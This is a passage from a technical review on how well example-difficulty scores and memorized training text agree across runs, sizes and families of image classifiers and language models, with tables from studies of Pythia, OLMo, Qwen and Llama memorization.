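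The test is weaker than it sounds, because a network with only one image to learn can succeed by giving everything the same label. The test would therefore miss any difficulty that appears only when a network has to tell images apart. Their explanation is still persuasive. Each training step follows the average gradient over many images. Images that have a lot in common push the parameters in the same direction, so nearly every step helps all of them, whereas fewer steps help an unusual image. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs, the sphynx is hard because it is the only one. If the set had two hundred other sphynxes, the same picture would be about as easy as the retriever.

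Hacohen and colleagues likewise found that an example could be easy in one dataset and hard in another. They also found that networks trained on different random parts of one dataset learned a common set of test images in almost the same order. Difficulty scores should therefore change less when a team draws a new sample of the same kind of data than when the composition of the data changes. A team that adds a large new source, removes near-copies or corrects many labels should recompute the scores, even if the model stays the same.

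### One common difficulty, and images that give away the architecture

Kwok and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of difficulty scores. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 forty times and computed a range of scores in each run. To compare architectures, they also trained wider, deeper, narrower and shallower versions of ResNet and VGG, another convolutional design, 20 times each.

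Different kinds of difficulty score largely agreed once they were averaged over runs. Even the least similar pair had a rank correlation above 0.6. Principal component analysis identifies the few dimensions that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. Here, one dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores, and nearly all the scores contributed to it equally. This suggests that scores such as loss and forgetting events mostly measure the same thing. However, the 85% figure comes from comparing different scores on one architecture, so it does not measure how much difficulty two architectures share.

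Rankings from individual runs were much less consistent. If two teams averaged a score over separate sets of five runs of the same network, the median image would move by 3% to 10% of the dataset between their rankings, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. The 95% range of movement reached 10% to 40% of the dataset. Even if the teams only divided the images into an easier and a harder half, they would put 5% to 20% of them in different halves. The scores of hard images varied most from run to run.

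Differences between architectures were nonetheless clear for many images. Kwok and colleagues fitted a simple statistical classifier to the scores of the eight images whose difficulty depended most on the architecture. For most kinds of score, the classifier correctly separated all held-out VGG-16 and ResNet-20 runs. It was less accurate with eight random images, and no better than chance with the eight images least sensitive to architecture. The most sensitive images also looked harder to the eye.

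A shared notion of difficulty may seem hard to square with so reliable a fingerprint, but the two measure different things. A correlation sums up all 50,000 images, while a fingerprint needs only a few on which two architectures differ by much more than the noise. Suppose that an image's score in one run is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts:

- a difficulty common to all architectures, with a variance of 1
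- a part specific to the architecture, with a variance of 0.1
- seed noise, with a variance of 0.25

Averaged over many seeds, the scores of two architectures would then correlate at 1/1.1, or 0.91. But on each of the eight most sensitive images out of 50,000, the two averages would differ by at least 1.7, more than three times the standard deviation of the noise in a single run (0.5). We could identify a run's architecture from its score on one of these images about 95% of the time. Using all eight, we would be wrong less than once in a million runs.

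The same arithmetic explains why Kwok and colleagues warn that only a minority of examples have scores independent of the model, even though other researchers report high correlations. With 20 or more runs per architecture, even small differences in score become statistically significant. Most of these differences would hardly matter to a team that wants to know roughly which images are hard, but they would matter a great deal if the team planned to act on a few individual images. The images that stand out on the proxy model may be the ones that score differently on the target model.

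Switching from ResNet to VGG changed the difficulty of examples more than making a ResNet deeper did. Differences in difficulty were slightly clearer between models with a larger gap in size, but many pairs of similar size also differed significantly, so size was a poor guide to agreement. A proxy with the same design as the target is therefore a better choice than one that only matches its size.

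### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

All the networks in that comparison were convolutional. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) compared a convolutional network, ResNet-18, with a small vision transformer, DeiT-Small. Both had already trained on ImageNet, and Daga and Ramu fine-tuned them on the same images from two smaller datasets, one of retinal scans from 820 patients and one of photographs of 200 bird species. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they recorded which training images each network labelled correctly.

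Daga and Ramu summarized each image's record by a decay constant, which is higher when the network forgets the image sooner after learning it. The constant poorly describes how forgetting proceeds, because networks usually relearn what they forget. As Daga and Ramu acknowledge, it mainly separates images that a network forgets at some point from those it never forgets. They trained each network with ten random seeds on identical data. The last column below shows their figures after the noise correction.

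| Dataset | Two runs of ResNet-18 | Two runs of DeiT-Small | One run of each | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The low agreement between the two architectures is partly due to the low same-model ceiling of each, but a substantial difference remains after correcting for this. The corrected figures are rough because the correction doesn't account for ties, and more than half of ResNet-18's constants and about three quarters of DeiT-Small's are tied at zero.

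DeiT-Small also trained for fewer epochs, so it had less time to forget examples. Daga and Ramu cut every run to the same length and found nearly the same gap between agreement within architectures and agreement between them. On the bird images, the two networks trained with different batch sizes, which could also explain the gap. On the retinal scans, architecture is the most likely explanation.

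Agreement was better among the images that the networks forgot most readily. The two networks' top 10% shared about 45% of their images for the retinal scans and 25% for the birds, against 10% by chance (converted from Jaccard similarity). The advantage over chance shrank as the selection widened to the top half. Ties probably account for some of this, since DeiT-Small's images beyond the top quarter all score zero and any wider selection includes an arbitrary subset of them.

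These correlations are far below the 0.87 to 0.99 that Hacohen and colleagues reported, but the figures are not comparable. Hacohen and colleagues averaged over many runs of networks that started from random parameters, while Daga and Ramu compared single runs of pretrained networks and used a coarser score. No published study appears to have trained vision transformers and convolutional networks from scratch and compared the difficulty of individual training images with enough runs to set a ceiling for both.

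### Language models

There is less evidence on language models. No published study appears to have ranked individual training passages by difficulty for several model families and compared the agreement between families with the agreement between training runs of the same model. Several studies come close, but each uses a different unit of comparison.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) examines preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. It compares 40 runs, which combine four model sizes with ten subsets of the training data. For each of 300 test examples, it records when each run began to separate the better answer from the worse by a set margin. The examples reached that margin in much the same order in all 40 runs. The comparison didn't include training examples or other model families.

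*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which models learn about 100 tasks. The rank correlations were 0.75 to 0.87 between Pythia models of different sizes, but only 0.43 to 0.58 between three sizes of OLMo 2. Models from the same family did not always agree more closely than models from different families. The 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 correlated at 0.70, and Crystal, a model from the LLM360 project, correlated at 0.74 with the smallest OLMo 2. But each task contains many examples, and two models can learn tasks in the same order while disagreeing about which examples within each task are difficult.

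Models agree very closely on how hard single words are to predict. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares the probabilities assigned to words by models that include a transformer and two alternatives to it, Mamba and RWKV. From the 80th training step onwards, these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, both across seeds and across architectures. A language model has learned very little by step 80, so the early agreement probably reflects little more than which words are common. Rare words are hard for every model, much as Meding's impossible images are.

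Whole passages have the same problem. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) measures the difficulty of a 2,048-token passage by its average loss. A measure based on word frequency correlated with that loss at 0.73 on average across model sizes, and two other measures of vocabulary correlated with it at 0.62 and 0.76. If two models' losses each correlated at 0.73 with word frequency and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. A correlation of 0.5 between two language models' losses may therefore reflect only word frequency, unless it also holds among passages with similar vocabulary.

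### Scoring difficulty in practice

How many runs to average depends on the score. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) used eight seeds to measure the single-run reliability of two scores. EL2N, the size of a network's prediction error early in training, had a reliability of 0.58 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and 0.55 on CIFAR-10. Dynamic uncertainty, which measures how much the probability of the recorded label fluctuates from epoch to epoch, had a reliability of 0.84 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on CIFAR-10.

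The table converts such figures into numbers of runs, using the averaging formula for reliability. The CIFAR-100 rows use Li and Ni's estimates, and the other rows use Daga and Ramu's reported rank correlations between runs.

| Score | Data and model | Reliability of one run | Runs for a reliability of about 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic uncertainty | CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Epoch when first learned | Retinal scans, DeiT-Small | 0.72 | 4 |
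| EL2N | CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 7 |
| Forgetting events | Retinal scans, DeiT-Small | 0.56 | 7 |
| Epoch when first learned | Retinal scans, ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 13 |
| Forgetting events | Retinal scans, ResNet-18 | 0.39 | 14 |

Five runs are a reasonable starting point if a score is steady from run to run, but too few if it isn't. On a large dataset, two runs are enough for a first estimate of reliability, which the team can use to work out how many more it needs.

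Scores computed over the whole of training tend to be more consistent than scores from a single epoch. Counts of forgetting events are an exception, perhaps because most images have none or only one. Kwok and colleagues found little variation between runs in the area under the margin, which is the gap between the probability of the recorded label and that of the most probable other label, averaged over training. Differences between architectures were also clearest in this score.

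Computing more kinds of score from the same runs helps little. When Kwok and colleagues combined their scores into one, the combined score varied between runs about as much as a typical single score, so extra compute is better used for more runs. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.64 between EL2N and dynamic uncertainty from different seeds, which rose to 0.88 after correction for noise. This is further evidence that the two scores mostly measure the same thing.

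If repeated full runs are impractical, an early score may work nearly as well. Daga and Ramu trained only the network's final layer for five epochs, then measured each image's loss. This loss correlated with the image's decay constant in a different run of the same network at 0.29 to 0.43. In the same set of runs, decay constants from two complete runs correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.35 to 0.53.

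Scores from different runs have to be matched by a fixed identifier for each example, such as its file name. In an earlier version of their study, Daga and Ramu matched images by position in the training set, but each image's position changed with the seed. They got correlations near zero and concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. Correlating a run with itself using the same code is a simple check, and should give exactly 1.

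Sorting examples into broad bands is safer than relying on exact ranks, even when the scores are good. If two models' scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5, the models share only about a third of their hardest tenth, but 84% of one model's hardest tenth falls in the other's harder half. That figure rises to 98% at a correlation of 0.8. Examples close to a boundary will still change bands, so it helps to leave a gap between bands. Chatterjee and Zielinski did this when they built an easy and a hard version of ImageNet, discarding the images that exactly four of their eight runs got wrong.

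Two models can rank natural groups of examples similarly by average difficulty even when they rank individual examples differently. Daga and Ramu's retinal scans fall into seven diagnostic classes. The order of the classes by average decay constant is nearly the same for both networks, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.30 for single images. Seven classes are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but averaging over dozens or hundreds of images removes much of the noise.

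Rankings within a single category need more caution. Li and Ni examined each CIFAR-100 category separately, with about 500 images in each and scores averaged over two runs. In some categories, the estimated reliability was close to zero. The ten images ranked hardest in such a category would depend largely on the random seed, even with the same model.

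## Memorization in smaller and larger models of one family

Language models of different sizes in the same family memorize much of the same text, as we would expect from models with so much in common. The larger model usually reproduces the passages that the smaller one reproduces, along with many others. A team can therefore expect the larger model to have memorized a passage that the smaller one has memorized, but can't use the smaller model to rule out memorization by the larger one.

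### Nested sets

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models of several sizes on the same million examples from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They used the exact-continuation test, with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token match.

The model with 1.4 billion parameters (1.4B) memorized 96% of the examples that the 1B model memorized. The 1.4B model memorized about 1,700 examples and the 12B model memorized 3,327. They had 1,372 in common, or about 80% of the 1.4B model's examples. Two random sets of the same sizes would have shared about six examples. Even random sets drawn from the 50,000 most compressible examples would have shared only about 113.

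These examples contain no exact duplicates of one another, so repetition doesn't explain the overlap. Pythia models of any size seem to memorize some passages easily. Borkar and colleagues trained the 1.4B model three times, with the data in a different order each time, and the model memorized at least 494 of the same examples in all three runs.

The 1.4B model's 1,700 examples are the combined total from those three runs, so a single run would have found fewer of the examples that the 12B model memorized. Borkar and colleagues repeated the runs only for the smaller models. Without a second 12B run, we don't know how much overlap to expect between two runs of that size, and some of the 20% that the 12B model failed to reproduce may be due to differences in random seed.

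### A reliable warning but an incomplete list

The most detailed comparison of sizes dates from 2023. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested eight Pythia models on their own pretraining data, with a 32-token prompt and an exact 32-token continuation. They treated each smaller model's memorized set as a prediction of the 12B model's set and measured two things:

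- Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized sequences that the 12B model also memorized.
- Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorized sequences that the smaller model also memorized.

The last three columns below convert their results into counts for every 10,000 sequences that the 12B model memorized.

| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
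| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% | 1,970 | 8,030 | 90 |
| 160M | 94.8% | 28.9% | 2,890 | 7,110 | 160 |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% | 4,010 | 5,990 | 260 |
| 1B | 93.1% | 51.2% | 5,120 | 4,880 | 380 |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% | 5,540 | 4,460 | 440 |
| 2.8B | 90.9% | 65.8% | 6,580 | 3,420 | 660 |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% | 7,950 | 2,050 | 1,040 |

The smallest model has the most reliable list and the least complete one. Its low recall comes almost entirely from how little it memorizes, as a simple identity shows:

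recall = precision × (number the small model memorized / number the large model memorized)

The 70M model memorized about 21% as many sequences as the 12B model, so its recall could have been at most about 21%, even if the 12B model had memorized every sequence the 70M model did.

For a team using the 1.4B model to check whether a passage is safe, the most important errors are sequences that the 12B model memorized but the 1.4B model did not. The 12B model memorized 1.62% of its training sequences overall, including 92.6% of those the 1.4B model had memorized and about 0.73% of those the 1.4B model had not. Finding that the 1.4B model has not memorized a sequence therefore cuts the estimated risk by only a little more than half. Pythia's training data has about 146 million sequences, so the check would miss roughly a million that the 12B model memorized.

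Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison, requiring a match twice as long. Precision fell by about one percentage point and recall by two to seven. They also repeated the comparison with Pythia models trained on a deduplicated copy of the data, and recall rose slightly for every size except 1.4B. This suggests, but only weakly, that repeated text isn't the main reason for the agreement, because the deduplicated models went through their data one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back.

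An unfinished copy of the large model was no better as a predictor. After 16% of its training, the 12B model had memorized only half of the sequences in its own final set. A fully trained 1.4B model takes about 12% of the compute and found 55% of them. (An early draft of the paper gave much higher recall for unfinished models because of a coding error.)

Recall may be much lower in other settings. Borkar and colleagues also compared the pretrained 2.8B and 12B Pythia models, before the end of training, on about a million pretraining sequences. The 2.8B model had memorized 2,785 and the 12B model 16,133, with 2,117 in common. Precision was therefore 76% and recall 13%, compared with 91% and 66% in the table. The 12B model memorized at nearly the same rate in both studies, but the 2.8B model's rate was only about a quarter of what Biderman and colleagues' figures imply. Borkar and colleagues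 used a 50-token match and sequences from just before the checkpoint they tested, but neither choice obviously explains so large a difference. They describe these runs as early experiments, so Biderman and colleagues' figures are probably more reliable for Pythia, but they remain uncertain.

The identity also limits recall in other families. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on the FineWeb examples, the 1B model memorized 0.40% of them and the 7B model memorized 8.90%. The small model's recall could not exceed 4.5%, even if the 7B model had memorized every example the 1B model did. For Qwen 3, the 1.7B model memorized 0.86% and the 8B model 3.45%, so the limit is 25%. A team can calculate this limit from the two memorization rates, without checking which examples each model memorized.

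How a small model was trained also affects how well its memorization predicts a larger model's. Developers often make small models by distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. Borkar and colleagues distilled their fine-tuned 12B model into a 1.4B model, using the same million examples. The table compares how well the distilled model and the ordinary 1.4B model predict which examples the 12B model memorized.

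| 1.4B model | Examples memorized | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 1,700 | 81% | 41% |
| Distilled from the 12B model | 706 | 98% | 21% |

The distilled model learned directly from the 12B model, yet it identified only half as many of that model's memorized examples. Anyone using a smaller model from the same family as a proxy should check whether its developer distilled it.

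### What the larger model adds

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* measures memorization in 20 models from six families, using the 32-token test that Biderman and colleagues used. Within a family, each doubling in model size raises the memorization rate by roughly the same amount. The 2023 survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* describes earlier studies with the same pattern. In one comparison it cites, GPT-Neo performed better than a GPT-2 model of the same size but did not memorize more, which suggests that size mattered more than ability.

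The kind of text that models memorize also changes with size, as the next table shows for the smallest and largest models listed for each family. Structured text means code, mathematics and other text with a strict grammar, and free text means ordinary prose. The remainder is semi-structured text, such as legal documents.

| Family | Sizes | Structured text | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1B to 12B | 75.1% to 74.3% | 5.5% to 8.6% |
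| OLMo 1 | 1B to 7B | 57.1% to 49.7% | 10.6% to 15.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B to 32B | 44.7% to 39.8% | 45.6% to 48.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 7B to 32B | 49.0% to 44.4% | 44.7% to 47.7% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 65.9% to 58.7% | 21.9% to 28.1% |

The free-text share rises in all five families. The shares are hard to compare between families, partly because the OLMo 2 figure for free text includes mixed documents. Larger models can memorize more structured text even if its share falls. According to Biderman and colleagues' figures, Pythia 12B memorized about 1.8 times as many sequences as Pythia 1B. If the shares in the table applied to those sequences, the 12B model would have memorized about 80% more structured text and nearly three times as much free text.

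The passages that a small proxy misses are therefore more likely to be prose than the ones it finds. Larger models also memorize text with rarer words. Both are problems for a team worried about letters or medical notes, because a small model's list of memorized passages will be mostly code and boilerplate.

The average amount of memorization is easier to predict than which individual sequences a model will memorize. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) tracks how strongly Pythia models memorize batches of data over the course of training. The 410M model's pattern predicted the 12B model's well, but the patterns of the 70M and 160M models predicted it less well, perhaps because their training was unstable. Yet in Biderman and colleagues' test, the same 410M model missed 60% of the individual sequences that the 12B model memorized.

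### From near copies to exact copies

A yes-or-no test doesn't show how close a small model came to reproducing a passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured this for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They cut *The Great Gatsby*, which was in the training data, into 13,390 overlapping sequences of 100 tokens. For each sequence, they estimated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 with at most five token edits.

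There are far too many possible near copies to check one by one, so the search extends the 20 most probable partial continuations one token at a time and adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near copy, because the search can miss some. A sequence counts as extractable if the total is at least 0.001, or one success in a thousand attempts.

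| Llama 2 model | Extractable sequences | Exact copy extractable | Only near copies extractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 240 | 164 | 76 |
| 13B | 535 | 327 | 208 |
| 70B | 4,324 | 2,718 | 1,606 |

The 7B model's list of extractable sequences could cover at most 5.6% of the 70B model's. Among sequences extractable at all three sizes, the median extraction probability rose from 3.7% in the 7B model to 69.3% in the 70B model. The extraction probability measured on a smaller proxy model may therefore greatly understate how often a larger model would reproduce the same passage.

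Near copies from a smaller model helped predict which sequences would become exactly extractable in a larger one. Of the 76 sequences that the 7B model could produce only as near copies, 31 (41%) became exactly extractable in the 13B model, compared with 2.4% of all sequences in the book. From 13B to 70B, 106 of 208 such sequences (51%) did, compared with 20% of all sequences. These counts overstate the independent evidence because a new sequence starts every 20 characters, so neighbouring sequences share most of their text and one memorized paragraph can add many to the count.

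The increase with size also depended heavily on the book. The figures below are for exact copies, which can be scored without the search.

| Book | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.21% | 2.46% | 20.91% |
| *Winnie the Pooh* | 0.39% | 0.78% | 10.86% |
| *Orlando* | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.31% |

The three books rank in the same order at every model size. This is another case where averages carry over better than lists, though three books are a very small sample. The 7B model's result for *Orlando* was zero, while the 70B model could reproduce some passages. As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on chapters of a book published in 2025, after Llama 2 was trained. None of the three models produced a match, so ordinary predictability is unlikely to explain the results for the novels.

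The search also showed that exact matching can miss memorized text. The test copy of *The Great Gatsby* has a typo, "whe Daisy". Under the sampling rule, the 70B model had no chance of reproducing the typo but a 63% chance of producing the passage with "when" and otherwise unchanged. An exact test would count that passage as not memorized. Some examples that seem to drop out of the memorized set as models grow may be corrections of this kind. The effect varies, however. On Enron emails, larger Pythia models put more of their probability on the exact text, whose median share of the near-copy total was 5% for the 1B model and 62% for the 12B model.

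### Examples that larger models memorize less

Image classifiers show a different pattern. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) used Feldman and Zhang's subtraction score, which compares networks that trained on an image with networks that did not. As the networks grew, the score fell for most images, but for others it rose steadily, or rose and then fell.

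The four invented photographs illustrate this. Suppose that 90% of small networks label the sphynx correctly if they trained on it and 28% do if they didn't, for a score of 0.62. A larger network might learn enough about cats to recognize a hairless one without training on that photograph. If these figures rose to 98% and 80%, the score would fall to 0.18. Better general knowledge cannot help a network predict the tabby's incorrect label, "dog". A larger network has more capacity to memorize that label, so the tabby's score might rise from 0.87 to 0.98.

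Whether a smaller model's memorized set falls within a larger model's may therefore depend on how memorization is defined. Unlike the subtraction score, the extraction test also counts passages that a model could complete from general knowledge. Larger models are generally better at predicting text, so they should complete most of the predictable passages that smaller ones complete, whether or not they have memorized them. This could account for some of the high precision in the Pythia results, especially with a continuation of only 32 tokens. Counting predictable passages matters less for a team that wants to know what a model will output than for one that wants to know what removing a passage from the training data would change.

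Scores that take less compute may not settle the question, because Lukasik and colleagues found that several common substitutes for the subtraction score did not show the trends with model size. A simple partial check for fine-tuned language models is to give the same prompts to each model as it was before fine-tuning. Any passage it already completes correctly should be removed from the list before the two sizes are compared.

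## Memorization across model families

Models from different developers have less in common than models of one family, because their tokenizers, pretraining data and often their designs differ. Research on whether they memorize the same text seems to conflict. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models on the same million web examples and found no memorized example shared between the families. But studies of books find that models from different companies memorize many of the same books, and often the same passages.

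The finding about books is convincing for famous, frequently copied text, but it is harder to accept the finding of no overlap, because chance alone should have produced some.

### Zero overlap is below chance

Borkar and colleagues compared their 1.4B Pythia model with OLMo 2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B, then compared Pythia 12B with OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They found no memorized examples shared between families at either scale, although models within each family overlapped as usual. If two models memorized examples independently, the number they shared would be about one million times the product of their memorization rates.

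| Pair | Memorization rates | Shared examples expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 1B | 0.17% and 0.40% | 7 |
| Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.17% and 0.86% | 15 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.40% and 0.86% | 34 |
| Pythia 12B and Qwen 3 8B | 0.33% and 3.45% | 114 |
| Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 7B | 0.33% and 8.90% | 294 |
| OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 3 8B | 8.90% and 3.45% | 3,070 |

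OLMo 2 7B memorized about 89,000 examples and Qwen 3 8B about 34,500, so they should share about 3,070 by chance. With an expected overlap that large, it is practically impossible for them to share none by chance. If the expected overlap were only seven, a count of zero should come up about once in 900 attempts. The expected overlap is even larger if both models tend to memorize compressible text. Two independent draws of those sizes from the 200,000 most compressible examples would share about 15,000.

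If model families memorized examples independently of one another, they would still share about as many as chance predicts. They would share none only if the examples memorized by one family were systematically not memorized by the others.

The wording of the result could also mean that no example was memorized by all three families. Only 0.06 such examples would be expected by chance for the small models, so finding none would be unremarkable. For the large models, ten would be expected, and the probability of finding none is about 1 in 25,000. But Borkar and colleagues call the families' selections "mutually exclusive", which suggests they meant that no two families memorized the same example.

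### Inductive bias or mismatched text

Borkar and colleagues attribute the lack of overlap to inductive bias, including differences in tokenization and attention. As evidence, they report that examples memorized by one model family had high perplexity for the other two, meaning that the other models predicted their tokens poorly.

Inductive bias could easily make the overlap small, but it is less clear how it could push it below chance. Some feature of Pythia's design might make certain passages easy for Pythia to memorize, but that would not explain why OLMo 2 would fail to memorize those passages in particular.

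Another possible explanation is that the comparison did not line up the same stretches of text. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and no published study appears to have tested it. Each example was 256 tokens long, but different tokenizers can split the same text into quite different numbers of tokens. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* mentions 64-token sequences from OLMo 2 that come to only 46 tokens under Llama 2's tokenizer.

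Suppose tokenizer A averages 4 characters per token, tokenizer B averages 4.5, and each splits the same long text into 256-token examples. A's first example covers 1,024 characters and B's covers 1,152. The memorization test skips the first 50 tokens of an example and checks the next 50, which in the first example are characters 200 to 400 for A and 225 to 450 for B. The tenth examples start 1,152 characters apart, which is more than the length of one of A's examples.

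The effect on the overlap depends on how the experimenter matches the examples. The table shows what would happen if both models had memorized the same passages.

| How the text is cut | How examples are matched | Overlap found |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the same characters for both models | By example number | High |
| Separately by each tokenizer | By example number | About the chance level |
| Separately by each tokenizer | By identical text | About zero |

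Only the last arrangement would produce a zero without real avoidance. In describing the comparison, Borkar and colleagues don't say how they cut or matched the examples.

The perplexity result is the best evidence against this explanation. If OLMo 2 had memorized a passage that Pythia also memorized, its perplexity on that passage should be low wherever the cuts fall. But high perplexity is odd here because the memorized examples are highly compressible, which usually means repetitive, and a language model can often predict repetitive text by copying from earlier in the passage. The high perplexity may mean that the passages were not lined up properly in this test either.

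For the examples that Pythia memorized, compressed size per token correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between the three families, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations. The compressor, zlib, is an ordinary file-compression program that doesn't use the language models, so a given text has the same compressed size for every family and only the token count differs. The correlations therefore show that the tokenizers cut these texts into similar numbers of tokens, which is little evidence about whether the same texts are easy for the different models.

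Borkar and colleagues also provide better evidence that the families tend to memorize similar text. For each family, they trained a simple classifier to predict which examples a distilled model would memorize. Compressibility was the strongest predictor for all three families on the web examples. The OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 classifiers identified every memorized example in their tests, with very few false positives.

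At those error rates, the OLMo 2 classifier would flag about 2,500 of the million examples and the Qwen 3 classifier about 3,800. If both mainly flagged the most compressible text, most of the examples flagged for OLMo 2 would also be flagged for Qwen 3. Two independent selections from so small a pool should have several hundred examples in common. This calculation is rough because the classifiers also used other features, but it makes an overlap of zero even harder to explain by inductive bias.

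### The same passages from the same books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They started a new test every 10 characters in each book, giving the model 50 tokens and computing the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%.

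This design largely avoids the problem of mismatched text because the results are plotted by character position in the book, which is the same for every tokenizer. A new test also starts every 10 characters, which gives many chances to detect a passage that a model has memorized.

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but different models had often memorized the same passages. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models, which came from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, had all memorized passages at about 170,000 and 480,000 characters into the book. Both passages contain famous quotations, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that many copies of the quotations exist online.

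A model can memorize passages that appear in a book without training on the book itself. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it could reproduce text from four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included verses from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Llama 3.1 models, which did train on the book, also gave the same areas high probabilities.

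*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek agree closely in what they memorize. The share of each book memorized has a correlation of at least 0.90 between models. The word-level overlap between models is 90% to 97% of each model's agreement with itself.

A model that has memorized nearly all of a book will inevitably share some memorized passages with other models. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, so it would also have memorized almost any passage that another model had. *Beloved* is a better test of whether models memorize the same passages, because Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering only about 12.5% of it, and most of the other models covered less.

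Models can overlap in which passages they memorize but differ greatly in how much they memorize. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 5.8% for the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The next table shows coverage of two books by models that were all trained on Books3, counting only passages with a probability of at least 1%.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B |
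|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 25.48% | 90.89% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.27% | 0.38% |

The Llama models have memorized far more of *Harry Potter* than of *Sandman Slim*, while Pythia 12B has memorized nearly the same share of each. At a stricter threshold of 50%, Pythia's order reverses, with 0.08% of *Harry Potter* and 0.26% of *Sandman Slim*. Shares this small amount to a few short passages, so the reversal may mean little. Still, a team that used Pythia 12B to find the books most at risk in Llama 3.1 70B could miss one that the larger model had memorized almost completely.

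### Why web examples and books could differ

The two kinds of study differ in at least four ways that could affect agreement.

| | Web examples (Borkar and colleagues) | Books (Cooper and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the text | No exact duplicates, three to five passes through the data | Many copies and quotations online for popular books |
| Training stage | Fine-tuning, after different pretraining | Mainly pretraining |
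| Length of text | Separate 256-token examples | Whole books, tested every 10 characters |
| Match required | The model's most probable continuation is correct for all 50 tokens | The exact 50 tokens have a probability of at least 0.1% |

Duplication is probably the main reason that models from different families memorize some of the same text but not all of it. If a quotation appears thousands of times in every company's training data, any large model can easily memorize it, whatever its design. But a model will memorize a web page that appears just a few times only if something about the page suits that model, so small differences between families could change which pages each model memorizes. Random variation between seeds explains only part of these differences in memorization, because the three Pythia runs had hundreds of memorized examples in common.

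The training stage matters because models start fine-tuning with different knowledge, and Qwen 3 was pretrained on much more data than Pythia. Feldman and Zhang found an extreme case of this effect in image classifiers. When they trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images had a memorization score above 0.25. They then kept the internal features of a network trained on all the images and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Only 38 images passed the same threshold, because the features already contained most of what the network had memorized.

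Agreement between models is easier to find in longer texts. If two models have memorized the same page of a novel, each will pass some of the overlapping tests, and both will show a peak in the same part of the book. An isolated web example allows only one test per model, at a position that depends on the model's tokenizer.

The strictness of the match has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 99% each, but gives the remaining one 10% and a different token 80%. The model's most probable continuation will contain the wrong token, so the passage fails the test used for the web examples. But the exact passage has a probability of 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.10, or about 6%, which is 60 times the threshold in the book study.

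All four differences could make agreement higher for books than for web examples. They would explain a small or near-chance overlap between fine-tuned models, but not an overlap far below chance.

### Similar kinds of text, very different amounts

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* covers six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. It tests each family on samples of its own pretraining data, so it can compare the kinds of text they memorize but not the individual passages.

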